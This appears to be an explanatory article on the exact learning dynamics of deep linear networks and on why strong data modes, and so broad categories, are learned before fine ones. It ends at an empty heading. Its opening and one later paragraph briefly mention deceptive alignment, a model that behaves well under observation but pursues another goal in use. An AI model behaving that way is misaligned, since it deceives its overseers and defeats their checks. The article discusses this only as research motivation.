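# Deep linear networks and the order in which neural networks learn concepts

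## What deep linear networks are and why their learning order is studied

A deep linear network is a neural network without the usual nonlinear steps between layers. It is not practical for products, but researchers study it because they can predict exactly what it will learn first during training, which they mostly cannot do for larger systems. Under a few assumptions about the data and the network's starting weights, it learns the statistically strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on. Researchers can work out this order in advance with some algebra on the data.

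Learning order interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, because training selects one of very many possible solutions. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that a large network has an enormous number of parameter settings that fit its training data perfectly but give very different outputs on other inputs, so a model that behaves well under observation may not behave well in use. The argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to serve some other goal, also depends partly on what the model learns first.

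### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers, the input, into another list, the output. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable coefficients, the weights, and adds up the results. In an ordinary network the layer then passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights of a layer form a matrix, a table with one row for each number going out and one column for each number coming in. Without the nonlinear function, a layer is a matrix multiplication and nothing else, and the whole network computes

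$$\hat{y} = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x,$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat{y}$ the output, $W_1$ the weights of the first layer, and $L$, the number of layers, is at least two.

In a toy task, the input names a fruit, where $(1, 0)$ stands for a lemon and $(0, 1)$ for an orange. The output is a sourness score and a sweetness score. The right answer is $(2, 1)$ for the lemon and $(1, 2)$ for the orange.

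Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and this theory usually uses the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and their targets. A network that answers $(1, 1)$ for the lemon has an error of 1 on that example, all of it from the sourness score. Gradient descent reduces the error in small steps. At each step, it calculates how fast the error would rise if each weight increased slightly, then moves that weight a small distance in the opposite direction, and further where the slope is steeper. As the steps get smaller, the jagged path of the weights approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow. The advantage of gradient flow is that a differential equation describes it, in which the rate of change of each weight equals minus the slope of the error with respect to that weight.

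### Why several matrices train differently from one

The product of several matrices is another matrix, so a deep linear network computes nothing that a single matrix could not. Finding the best matrix doesn't require training either, because ordinary least squares gives it in closed form, as Wendin and Altafini (2025) note in their survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. This objection to studying deep linear networks is old. Baldi quoted it in *Linear Learning* as "linear functions do not compute" and replied that he took the architecture as given and wanted to understand what happens during the learning phase.

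Training depends on the error as a function of the individual weights, and that function changes when the network has more than one layer. Suppose each layer has a single weight and the correct output is $s$ times the input. A one-layer network with weight $w$ has an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-w)^2$, whose graph is a bowl. A two-layer network with weights $a$ and $b$ multiplies the input by $ab$, so its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$. When $s = 1$, the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give zero error, but halfway between them, at $(0, 0)$, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. A convex function, such as the bowl, never rises between two of its lowest points, so the two-layer error is non-convex, even though the network is still linear in its input.

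The motion differs too. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = s - w \qquad \text{for one layer, and} \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \quad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab) \qquad \text{for two.}$$

In the two-layer case, each weight's speed has the other weight as a factor. If every weight starts at 0.01, again with $s = 1$, the single weight starts changing at a speed of 0.99 and slows down as it nears the target. The paired weights start changing at about 0.01, roughly a hundred times more slowly, and speed up as they grow. If they started at exactly zero, they would never move, even though the error there is far from its minimum. A point where the gradient is zero but the error still decreases in some direction is called a saddle point.

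With full matrices the same thing happens on a larger scale. For a network with two layers of weights, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, write the equations as

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}\left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma_x\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma_x\right) W_1^{\top}.$$

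Here $\tau$ only sets the unit of time. The matrix $\Sigma_x$ holds the correlations among the inputs, and the input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma_{yx}$ holds how strongly each output feature is associated with each input feature. (In this literature, "correlation" loosely means a sum or average of products, with no means subtracted.) The bracketed term is what the network still has to learn, and each layer's weights change at a rate given by that term multiplied by the other layer's weights.

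Because the error is squared and the network is linear, these equations depend on the data only through the two correlation matrices. Two data sets with the same matrices therefore produce exactly the same training run, however much they differ in other ways. A pattern that does not appear in pairwise correlations has no effect on the training of a deep linear network.

### Splitting the data into modes

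The tool that opens up the equations is the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Sigma_{yx} = s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + s_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0.$$

Each $v$ is a pattern across the inputs, and each $u$ is a pattern across the outputs. All the patterns have length one. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. A mode pairs one input pattern with one output pattern, and its singular value $s$ is the strength of that mode.

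For the fruit, adding up the two examples makes the input-output correlation matrix simply the table of right answers, with a column for each fruit (lemon, orange) and a row for each taste (sour, sweet). It splits like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \cdot \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

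The mode of strength 3 has $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ as both its input and output pattern, so it assigns both tastes equally to both fruits. The mode of strength 1 has $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ for both patterns, and it contrasts lemon with orange and sour with sweet. The squared strengths, 9 and 1, add up to 10, which is also the sum of the squared entries in the table. So a network that had learned only the stronger mode would output 1.5 for both tastes of both fruits and would already have removed nine tenths of the squared error. It would have learned that citrus fruit is sour and sweet, but not how lemons and oranges differ. According to the theory, a deep linear network that starts from small weights passes through roughly this state before it learns the right answers.

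### What the theory assumes

That prediction rests on assumptions, and some of them carry more of the weight than others.

The first assumption is that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that $\Sigma_x$ is the identity matrix and drops out of the equations. Training then depends on the data only through $\Sigma_{yx}$, which one singular value decomposition can separate into its components. The fruit inputs satisfy this condition, as do any inputs that name one item at a time. For other data, a standard preprocessing step called whitening transforms the inputs so that the condition holds. Without it, the course of learning would reflect the correlations among the inputs as well as those between input and output. This would happen, for example, if the inputs were photographs and lemons looked much like oranges. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a study of a newer training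 algorithm, still lists the assumption as a requirement for solving gradient flow.

Small initial weights are a different sort of assumption, because the learning order itself depends on them. Saxe and colleagues present them as a model of the *tabula rasa*, a learner with almost no knowledge. Small weights keep the layers balanced, so that $a$ and $b$ in the example above stay nearly equal and one number can track both. They also start every mode close to zero, so which mode is learned first depends on the modes' strengths rather than on chance differences in the starting weights. When the weights start well away from zero, according to Wendin and Altafini, training converges faster and the network learns all the modes at the same time, so there is hardly an order to predict.

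Small weights alone do not make the solution exact. From a random start, the modes interfere with one another because they compete for the same hidden units (the numbers passed between layers). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, removed this interference by choosing initial weights already aligned with the modes of the data. Real training runs don't start this way, because that would require decomposing the data beforehand. Saxe and colleagues therefore also ran simulations from small random weights and found that the exact curves were an excellent approximation.

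Finally, tiny steps let us describe training with the differential equation known as gradient flow. They also make the order of the examples irrelevant, because the weights barely move while the network sees the whole data set. The statistics of the whole set therefore drive the change, and any single example has little effect. However, gradient flow leaves out any effects that large steps and noisy gradients have on training in practice.

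### Where the theory came from

The mathematics of the error surface came first. In the late 1980s researchers had noticed that gradient descent on neural networks seldom got stuck in a bad local minimum, a dip in the error surface that is lower than its surroundings but well above the lowest point. They had simulations to support this and no proof. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, took up the linear case for that reason, while conceding that many people thought linear units uninteresting. They proved that with one hidden layer the error surface has a single minimum and that every other point of zero gradient is a saddle. ("Single" needs a qualification. One can always multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing what the network computes, so the minimum is really a whole family of equivalent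 settings.)

Their proof also identifies which modes the network has learned at each saddle point. For example, if the data has four modes and uncorrelated inputs, a network with only two hidden units can learn only two of the modes. Of the six possible pairs, the two strongest modes give the minimum, and the other five pairs give saddle points. The settings in which the network has learned one mode or none are also saddle points. Training can slow down near a saddle point where the network has learned the wrong modes, but there is always a direction from there that lowers the error.

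Baldi and Hornik stated in 1989 that the main features of this landscape also hold with several hidden layers, and Baldi sketched an argument for it. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, treated the claim as a conjecture and proved it for linear networks of any depth and width. He also found that deeper networks have a more difficult kind of saddle point, where the way down can't be found from the curvature of the surface.

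Knowing the shape of the surface is not enough to predict which path training takes across it or how long each stretch lasts. Interest in the path came largely from psychology. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) modelled human knowledge of everyday things with connectionist networks, which are made of simple neuron-like units. Their *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008) describes learning as the gradual adjustment of connection weights in response to experience. Given an item such as a canary, the network had to produce its properties. During training it learned to distinguish animals from plants before birds from fish, much as infants grasp broad categories before subtle ones. But these networks were nonlinear, and a simulation can show that an order appears without explaining why.

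McClelland then worked on the explanation with Andrew Saxe and Surya Ganguli. In their 2013 paper, they removed the nonlinearity from the network and solved the equations for how it learns. Much of the paper concerns engineering questions, such as how much extra layers slow training and which initial weights avoid the delay. They returned to the psychology in their 2018 paper, which builds directly on the earlier simulations and often uses the same modelling strategy in a linear setting. They were not the first to solve a case of these equations. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) begin their list of such work with a 1998 analysis by Kenji Fukumizu, but they credit the 2013 paper with first showing that the modes are learned one after another.

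Simon and his co-authors compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems that physicists solve completely to learn what to look for in complicated ones. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), a statistical physics review, describes an exact solution for networks of any depth on data of any structure as the gold standard, and identifies the linear case as the one where this has proved possible. Researchers are still extending the method to new questions. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses exact solutions to study how a concept comes to occupy a consistent direction in a network's internal activity. Many tools for detecting or steering concepts in AI models rely on such directions, but little is known about how they form during training.

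Levine considers an equally exact account of the nonlinear networks used in practice an open problem. People have still tried to guess the order. *Rambling about Forecasting the order in which functions are learned by NN*, a forum post written in 45 minutes, sorts abilities into early and late ones by how often each is useful and how many parts it needs. It places deceptive alignment somewhere in the middle, and its author calls the exercise "mostly a failure". The post also includes a small experiment in which a network had to predict the sign of the product of up to eight random numbers. Adding two factors seemed to delay success about tenfold. A deep linear network could not learn this task. With two or more factors, the sign of the product is independent of any single factor, so every entry of the input-output correlation matrix is zero and there is no mode to learn.

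## How each pattern in the data is learned: the exact solution

The two matrix equations that govern training are hard to solve because they contain products of three weights. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues simplified them by describing the weights in terms of the modes of the data instead of individual inputs and outputs. From a suitable starting point, the equations separate into one small problem per mode, each with a solution that fits on one line.

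### Rewriting the weights in terms of modes

Put the input patterns side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, the output patterns as the columns of a matrix $U$, and the strengths on the diagonal of a matrix $S$. The singular value decomposition is then $\Sigma_{yx} = U S V^{\top}$. Because the patterns have length one and are at right angles to one another, multiplying by $U$ or $V$ only rotates things. The rotated weights are

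$$\overline{W}_1 = W_1 V, \qquad \overline{W}_2 = U^{\top} W_2.$$

An entry of $W_1$ connects one input, such as the lemon, to one hidden unit. An entry of $\overline{W}_1$ connects a whole input pattern, such as "lemon and orange equally", to one hidden unit. Likewise, an entry of $\overline{W}_2$ connects a hidden unit to a whole output pattern. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the training equations become

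$$\tau \frac{d\overline{W}_1}{dt} = \overline{W}_2^{\top}\left(S - \overline{W}_2 \overline{W}_1\right), \qquad \tau \frac{d\overline{W}_2}{dt} = \left(S - \overline{W}_2 \overline{W}_1\right)\overline{W}_1^{\top}.$$

These equations have the same form as before, with the diagonal matrix $S$ in place of $\Sigma_{yx}$. In the new coordinates, the data link each input pattern only to its own output pattern.

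The weights can still mix the modes, however. Let the vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ hold the weights from input pattern $i$ into the hidden units, and let $\mathbf{b}_i$ hold the weights from the hidden units to output pattern $i$. Written out for one mode, the first equation is

$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf{a}_i}{dt} = (s_i - \mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{b}_i)\,\mathbf{b}_i \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{b}_j)\,\mathbf{b}_j,$$

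and the equation for $\mathbf{b}_i$ is the same with the letters swapped. The term before the minus sign pulls $\mathbf{a}_i$ towards $\mathbf{b}_i$ and makes both longer, until their product reaches the strength $s_i$. The sum after it pushes $\mathbf{a}_i$ away from the outgoing weights of every other mode. Saxe and colleagues describe these as cooperation within a mode and competition between modes.

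The competition disappears if each mode has its own direction among the hidden units. Suppose $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ both point along a direction $\mathbf{r}_i$, and the directions for different modes are orthogonal. Then every product $\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{b}_j$ in the sum is zero. The only remaining force on $\mathbf{a}_i$ points along $\mathbf{r}_i$, so the vectors stay along their directions and the products remain zero throughout training.

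In the fruit example with two hidden units, one such starting point gives one unit equal small weights from lemon and orange, and gives the other unit two small weights, one positive and one negative, so that each unit carries one mode.

### Two numbers per mode

With the directions fixed, only the lengths can change. Call them $a$ and $b$. They obey

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab),$$

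which are the equations given earlier for a network with a single weight in each of two layers. Saxe, in *Models of representation learning dynamics*, a set of lecture slides, accordingly pictures the full network as several one-dimensional chains running side by side.

A conservation law removes one of the two unknowns, which makes a simple solution possible. Multiplying the equation for $a$ by $2a$ and the equation for $b$ by $2b$ makes their right-hand sides identical, so $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the same rate and $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. This conservation law comes from a symmetry, since doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves their product, and therefore the error, unchanged.

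This explains why small starting weights keep the layers balanced. Suppose $a$ starts at 0.02 and $b$ at 0.01, so that one is twice the other. The difference of their squares is 0.0003 and remains so. When the product reaches a target of 1, both numbers are close to 1 and they differ by only 0.00015. Treating $a$ and $b$ as equal is therefore a small error if both start small. (Saxe and colleagues also solved the unequal case, which matters when one layer starts much larger than the other.)

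Now let $u = ab$ be the amount of the mode that the network has learned so far. (This $u$ is a plain number, unlike the output patterns $u_1, u_2, \ldots$) By the product rule, $\tau\, du/dt = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$, and when $a = b$ this becomes

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u).$$

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. While $u$ is small, the bracket is nearly $s$, so $u$ grows exponentially at a rate of about $2s/\tau$. As $u$ approaches $s$, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth stops.

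### How long a mode takes

To solve the equation, divide both sides by $u(s-u)$ and integrate. The quantity $\ln \frac{u}{s-u}$ turns out to rise at the constant speed $2s/\tau$. If the mode starts at $u_0$, then

$$u(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}.$$

The graph is an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero for a while, climbs, and levels off at $s$. At half height, $u = s/2$, the logarithm is zero, which gives the time to half-learning:

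$$t_{\text{half}} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right).$$

This formula predicts that stronger modes are learned first. With $u_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 3 is half-learned at about $1.33\tau$, a mode of strength 1 at $3.45\tau$, and a mode of strength 0.5 at $6.21\tau$. The times are not exactly inversely proportional to strength. The strongest of these modes is six times as strong as the weakest but is half-learned only 4.7 times as fast, because it has to grow further from the same starting value. The logarithm in the formula accounts for this difference.

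The strengths in the fruit example are 3 and 1. At time $2\tau$, the network has learned 2.95 of the stronger mode and 0.05 of the weaker one. For the lemon, it outputs a sourness of 1.50 and a sweetness of 1.45, which is close to the "citrus fruit is sour and sweet" stage. By $5\tau$, it outputs 1.98 and 1.02, nearly the correct values of 2 and 1.

How cleanly the modes separate depends on the length of the climb as well as the wait before it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) estimated the length of the climb at $2\tau/s$ in a companion conference paper, *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, by drawing a straight line through the steepest part of the curve. This length does not depend on $u_0$, so a smaller $u_0$ lengthens only the wait, and the climb can be made as brief as one likes relative to the wait. But the wait grows only with the logarithm of $1/u_0$.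 For a mode of strength 1 starting at 0.001, the climb lasts more than half as long as the wait. For the climb to last a tenth as long as the wait, $u_0$ would have to be about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. With two layers and ordinary small weights, neighbouring curves overlap a good deal unless their strengths are far apart.

In practice $\tau$ is one divided by the step size, and $t$ counts passes through the training data. The weights must change little during one pass, and the strongest mode changes them fastest, so it limits how large the step size can be. The weakest mode determines how long training takes. A data set with a wide range of strengths is therefore slow to learn completely, even with the best step size.

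### Why one matrix gives no order

It might seem obvious that a learner picks up strong patterns first. It is not true of a network with a single weight matrix. With uncorrelated inputs, the equation for each mode is then

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = s - u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u(t) = s\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right) + u_0\, e^{-t/\tau}.$$

Starting from zero, every mode in a one-matrix network is half-learned at $\tau \ln 2$, or about $0.69\tau$, whatever its strength, because a stronger mode grows faster at first but has proportionally further to go. At that moment the network's answer for the lemon is $(1, 0.5)$, half of the right answer, and the network never passes through a stage where it treats lemons and oranges alike.

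Strong modes finish slightly later than weak ones if finishing means coming within a fixed distance of the target, rather than a fixed fraction of it. A mode of strength 3 takes about $8.0\tau$ to come within 0.001 of its target, and a mode of strength 1 takes about $6.9\tau$.

With one matrix, $s$ sets only the target, but with two it also sets the rate at which the mode grows. Differences in growth rate compound because the layers are coupled. The companion paper gives a more intuitive account. A one-matrix network learns each association between an item and a property separately, so what it learns about lemons has no effect on what it learns about oranges. In a network with a hidden layer, the two fruits share hidden units, and the shared structure drives the learning.

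### More than two weight matrices

The same method works for any number of layers, if the starting weights line up so that each mode passes from layer to layer without mixing. Each mode then reduces to a chain of $L$ numbers, one for each weight matrix. If these start equal, each is $u^{1/L}$, and each changes at a speed proportional to the product of all the others. Adding up the $L$ contributions gives

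$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = L\, u^{\,2 - 2/L}\,(s - u).$$

Setting $L = 1$ or $L = 2$ recovers the equations above. For $L = 3$ the power of $u$ is $4/3$, for $L = 4$ it is $3/2$, and it approaches 2 as the network gets deeper. A higher power makes growth slower when $u$ is well below 1 and lets it speed up more sharply later. The table lists the times this equation gives, in units of $\tau$, when every mode starts at $u_0 = 0.001$.

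| Weight matrices | Half-learning, strength 3 | Half-learning, strength 1 | Half-learning, strength 0.5 | Climb from 10% to 90%, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 6.21 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 9.14 | 17.84 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 5.22 | 15.53 | 30.81 | 1.80 |

With four matrices instead of two, the mode of strength 1 takes more than four times as long to start rising noticeably, but the rise itself takes slightly less time. The learning curve looks much more like a sudden jump, and the gaps between the times at which different modes are learned widen.

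*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) proves a theorem about how much this helps to separate similar modes. It counts two modes as learned one after the other if the stronger has nearly reached its target before the weaker has moved much. With two matrices, the starting value that this requires shrinks exponentially as the two strengths get closer. With three or more, it shrinks only polynomially.

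If "nearly reached" means 90% and "moved much" means 10%, then with two matrices, modes of strength 2 and 1 separate when $u_0$ is below about 0.0007, but modes of strength 1.2 and 1 separate only when it is below about $10^{-11}$. With three matrices, the threshold for the closer pair is about 0.0006. Gissin and colleagues conclude that learning in distinct phases is possible in shallow models but hard to see in practice.

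Their model and the aligned chain are both simple, but Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that the effect of depth doesn't depend on that simplicity. They analyzed the product of all the weight matrices, let its patterns rotate during training, and allowed any smooth enough measure of error. They required only that the layers start balanced. At any moment, each singular value $\sigma$ of the product still changes at the speed it would have in a one-matrix network, multiplied by $L\sigma^{2-2/L}$. Depth enters the formula only through this factor, which speeds up large singular values and slows down small ones, and both effects grow with depth.

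This multiplier alone does not determine which mode is learned first, because the speed also depends on the data, but it does affect the solution the network reaches. Arora and colleagues tested this on matrix completion, where the network is given some entries of a table and has to fill in the rest. Many tables fit the given entries. Their target was a 100-by-100 table made up of only five modes, and when few entries were given, networks of three or four matrices recovered it much more accurately than networks of two. Deeper networks had a stronger tendency to settle on a few large modes and leave the others near zero. So when several solutions fit the data, the dynamics that produce the learning order also help determine which one the network reaches.

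Saxe and colleagues found that an infinitely deep network takes only a finite time longer to learn than one with two matrices, even though the waiting times in the table suggest that very deep networks should be extremely slow. Their comparison accounts for the smaller steps that deeper networks need. If the step size stays the same, the factor $L$ eventually dominates, and the predicted number of steps falls towards zero as depth increases. This prediction is an artefact of gradient flow, because real steps have to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/L$ to keep training stable.

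They checked this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with networks of 2 to 99 weight matrices. For each depth they tried twenty step sizes and kept the fastest. As depth increased, the learning times levelled off and the best step size fell about as predicted. The extra delay is finite but can still be long, because it is proportional to $s/u_0$. The small starting values that sharpen the learning order therefore also make deep networks slow to train, and Saxe and colleagues recommended large starting values for fast training.

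Weight decay, a common addition to training, makes a small start even riskier. It shrinks every weight at each step in proportion to the weight's size. In a chain with two matrices, the data pull a small weight $a$ upward at a rate of about $s a$, while decay at rate $\gamma$ shrinks it by $\gamma a$. The mode grows if $s$ is larger than $\gamma$ and otherwise does not grow. With three matrices, the pull is only about $s a^2$, which is smaller than $\gamma a$ whenever $a is small enough, however strong the mode is. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proved the general version for networks with a single output. With two or more hidden layers and any weight decay, the point where all weights are zero is a local minimum, and a network that starts too close to it stays there.

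### How well the formula matches simulations

The exact curves assume aligned starting weights, so they are only approximate when the weights start out random. Saxe and colleagues (2018) point out that the terms coupling different modes decay to zero during training, which is a reason to expect the error to be small.

The main simulation in the 2013 paper used 32 items, each with 1,000 features. A random process on a five-level branching tree generated the features, so items on nearby branches had similar features. The inputs were at right angles to one another, as the theory requires. The network had 32 hidden units and small random weights, with modes starting at about one millionth. The step size was 0.0005, which makes $\tau$ equal to 2,000 passes through the data. According to the formula, a mode of strength 50 should be half-learned after about 355 passes.

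Saxe and colleagues plotted seven of the modes, from the strongest to the 31st, against the predicted curves and called the match a reasonable approximation. They also repeated the simulation 100 times from different random weights and measured how much later than predicted each mode reached half its strength. Competition between modes should cause some delay. The plot's scale ends at 0.6, so the delays it shows are at most about 60% of the predicted time.

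The companion paper reports a closer match on an easier case, with a smaller tree, 10,000 features and only three distinct strengths. Ten runs from different random weights all stayed near the theoretical curves.

Noise in the gradients does not seem to change the order either. In *stochastic* gradient descent, the usual method in practice, each step uses only a few examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports simulations of a network with six weight matrices and a target with five modes. Ordinary gradient descent learned the modes in descending order of strength. Stochastic gradient descent also learned them in separate stages, but took longer on each. These results come only from simulations, and Wendin and Altafini write that it is not clear whether the modes are always learned one at a time when all of them interact.

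In the 2013 simulation, Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with the same number of layers on the same task. Its hidden units applied the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To compare the network with the theory, they computed the correlations between the inputs and the network's own outputs at each stage of training, and measured how much of each mode these correlations contained. The resulting curves were also close to the prediction.

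This was a fairly easy test. When x is near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so a tanh network with small weights starts out practically linear. The 32 inputs were also at right angles to each other, so a linear network could solve the task perfectly and the nonlinearity wasn't needed. Saxe and colleagues wrote that the agreement was "likely to be problem dependent", and that one should not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear regime.

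## Why broad categories are learned before fine ones

A deep linear network learns strong modes first, but whether those modes correspond to broad categories depends on the data. In their theory of semantic development, circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019, Saxe and colleagues showed that when items inherit their properties from common ancestors, the modes correspond to branches of the family tree, and broader branches have stronger modes. The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell birds from fish, an order called progressive differentiation.

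### Properties that mutate down a family tree

Earlier simulations of this kind of learning used small hand-made data sets, so it was hard to know what in the data produced the order. Saxe and colleagues instead generated data with a process that imitates evolution. For each property, a coin flip sets the value at the root of a tree to +1 (present) or −1 (absent). This value passes down every branch, switching sign on each with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Each tip of the tree is an item, and the value that reaches it is the item's value for that property. Repeating this independently for many properties gives a full data set.

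Two items that branched apart recently have had few chances to become different. Their similarity is the product of their values for each property, averaged over all properties, so identical items score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If their last common ancestor is $k$ branches above each of them, their expected similarity is $(1-2\varepsilon)^{2k}$. With four items in two pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the expected similarity is 0.49 for items in the same pair and 0.24 for items in different pairs.

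The modes of such data follow the branching points. One mode treats all four items alike, one contrasts the two pairs, and two more each contrast the members of a single pair. The squared strength of a contrast is proportional to an item's total similarity to its own side (including itself) minus its total similarity to the other side:

$$\text{between pairs: } (1 + 0.49) - (0.24 + 0.24) = 1.01, \qquad \text{within a pair: } 1 - 0.49 = 0.51.$$

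The broad contrast is therefore about 1.4 times as strong as the narrow one. It is stronger because items in the same pair are more alike than items from different pairs, which gives the data its tree structure.

In larger trees, strength falls at every step down from the root. Saxe and colleagues calculate that when each branching point has many branches, the time to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of branching points at that level. If every branch split into nine and each level added the same amount of similarity, each level would take about three times as long to learn as the one above it.

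### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Their smallest example has four living things and seven properties.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting shared properties gives the strengths. The canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon, one with the oak and one with the rose. For the mode that treats all items alike, the squared strength is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and for canary against salmon it is 3 − 2 = 1. The plants give the same sums. The last column below shows the learning times from the formula, with a starting value of $u_0 = 0.001$.

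| Mode | Input pattern (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Strength | Half-learned at |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animal or plant | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Bird or fish | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Tree or flower | (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | 1 | 3.45τ |

A network that has learned only the first mode predicts the average of the four correct answers for every item: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving and for having roots, and 0.25 for each unique property. The animal–plant mode then raises the prediction for moving to 1 for the animals and lowers it to 0 for the plants, and does the reverse for roots. At this stage the canary and the salmon still get identical predictions, including 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming. The last two modes are equally strong, so the network learns to separate bird from fish and tree from flower at the same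 time.

Items also move in the hidden layer as the network's answers change. An item's position along each mode is its entry in that mode's input pattern, multiplied by the square root of the amount of the mode learned so far. Canary and salmon therefore sit at almost the same point until the network learns the bird–fish mode.

Saxe and colleagues use this to explain why children apply new facts more narrowly as they get older. Suppose someone teaches the network that the oak has a new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden units to that property. The network also attributes the property to other items, more strongly the closer their hidden activity is to the oak's. If it has learned only the first mode, it attributes the property to the rose and the canary as strongly as to the oak. Once it has learned the animal–plant mode, the rose still gets 1, the same as the oak, but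 the canary gets only 0.21. At the end of training, the rose gets 0.37 and the canary 0.14.

The match between modes and taxonomy can be fragile. In their supplement, Saxe and colleagues add one property, such as being brightly coloured, that only the canary and the rose have. The animal–plant mode keeps its strength of √3, but two new modes replace the bird–fish and tree–flower modes. The first, of strength 1.36, contrasts canary and rose with salmon and oak, and the second, of strength 1, contrasts canary and oak with salmon and rose. Both new modes group the salmon with a plant, though none of its own properties has changed. Saxe and colleagues describe progressive differentiation as "an inevitable consequence" of training deep networks on hierarchical data, but when data only partly follow a hierarchy, the network learns whatever groupings are statistically strongest.

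### A temporary false belief about salmon

Halfway through training, the network predicts to some degree that salmon can fly. Its prediction for any item and property is a sum of contributions from the modes. For salmon and flying, the fully learned contributions are +0.25 from the first mode, +0.25 from the animal–plant mode, −0.5 from the bird–fish mode and 0 from the tree–flower mode. They add up to 0, the right answer, but the network learns them at different times. If it learned each mode completely before starting the next, its prediction would rise to 0.25, then to 0.5, and finally fall to 0.

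With $u_0 = 0.001$, the modes overlap, and the exact curves give a lower peak of about 0.38 at around $2.6\tau$. With $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, the prediction peaks at 0.48.

Gradient descent can make one answer worse because it reduces the total error over all 28 entries in the table, and whether the salmon can fly is only one of them. Before the network learns to tell animals from plants, it predicts 0.25 for flying for every item. The squared error is then 0.5625 for the canary and 0.0625 for each of the others, or 0.75 in total. Afterwards it predicts 0.5 for both animals and 0 for both plants, for a total of 0.5. The error for the salmon has quadrupled, but the total error for flying has fallen by a third. Over all seven properties, learning this one mode reduces the squared error from 5 to 2.

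The hidden layer makes this trade possible, since the network cannot learn from the canary that salmon can move without also partly predicting that salmon can fly. In a one-matrix network that starts from zero, all the modes grow in proportion, so the three contributions always cancel and the prediction that salmon can fly stays at zero. Saxe and colleagues prove that no prediction in a one-matrix network ever reverses direction.

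They offer this as an account of children's errors, such as the belief that worms have bones, which no child could have learned from experience with worms. The salmon example is a weaker error of this kind, because a prediction of 0.5 for a yes-or-no property means the network is unsure. But a network that has only learned to tell animals from plants gives every animal roughly the average properties of animals. If most of the animals in its data had bones, it would predict more confidently that worms have them too.

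### Categories in noisy data

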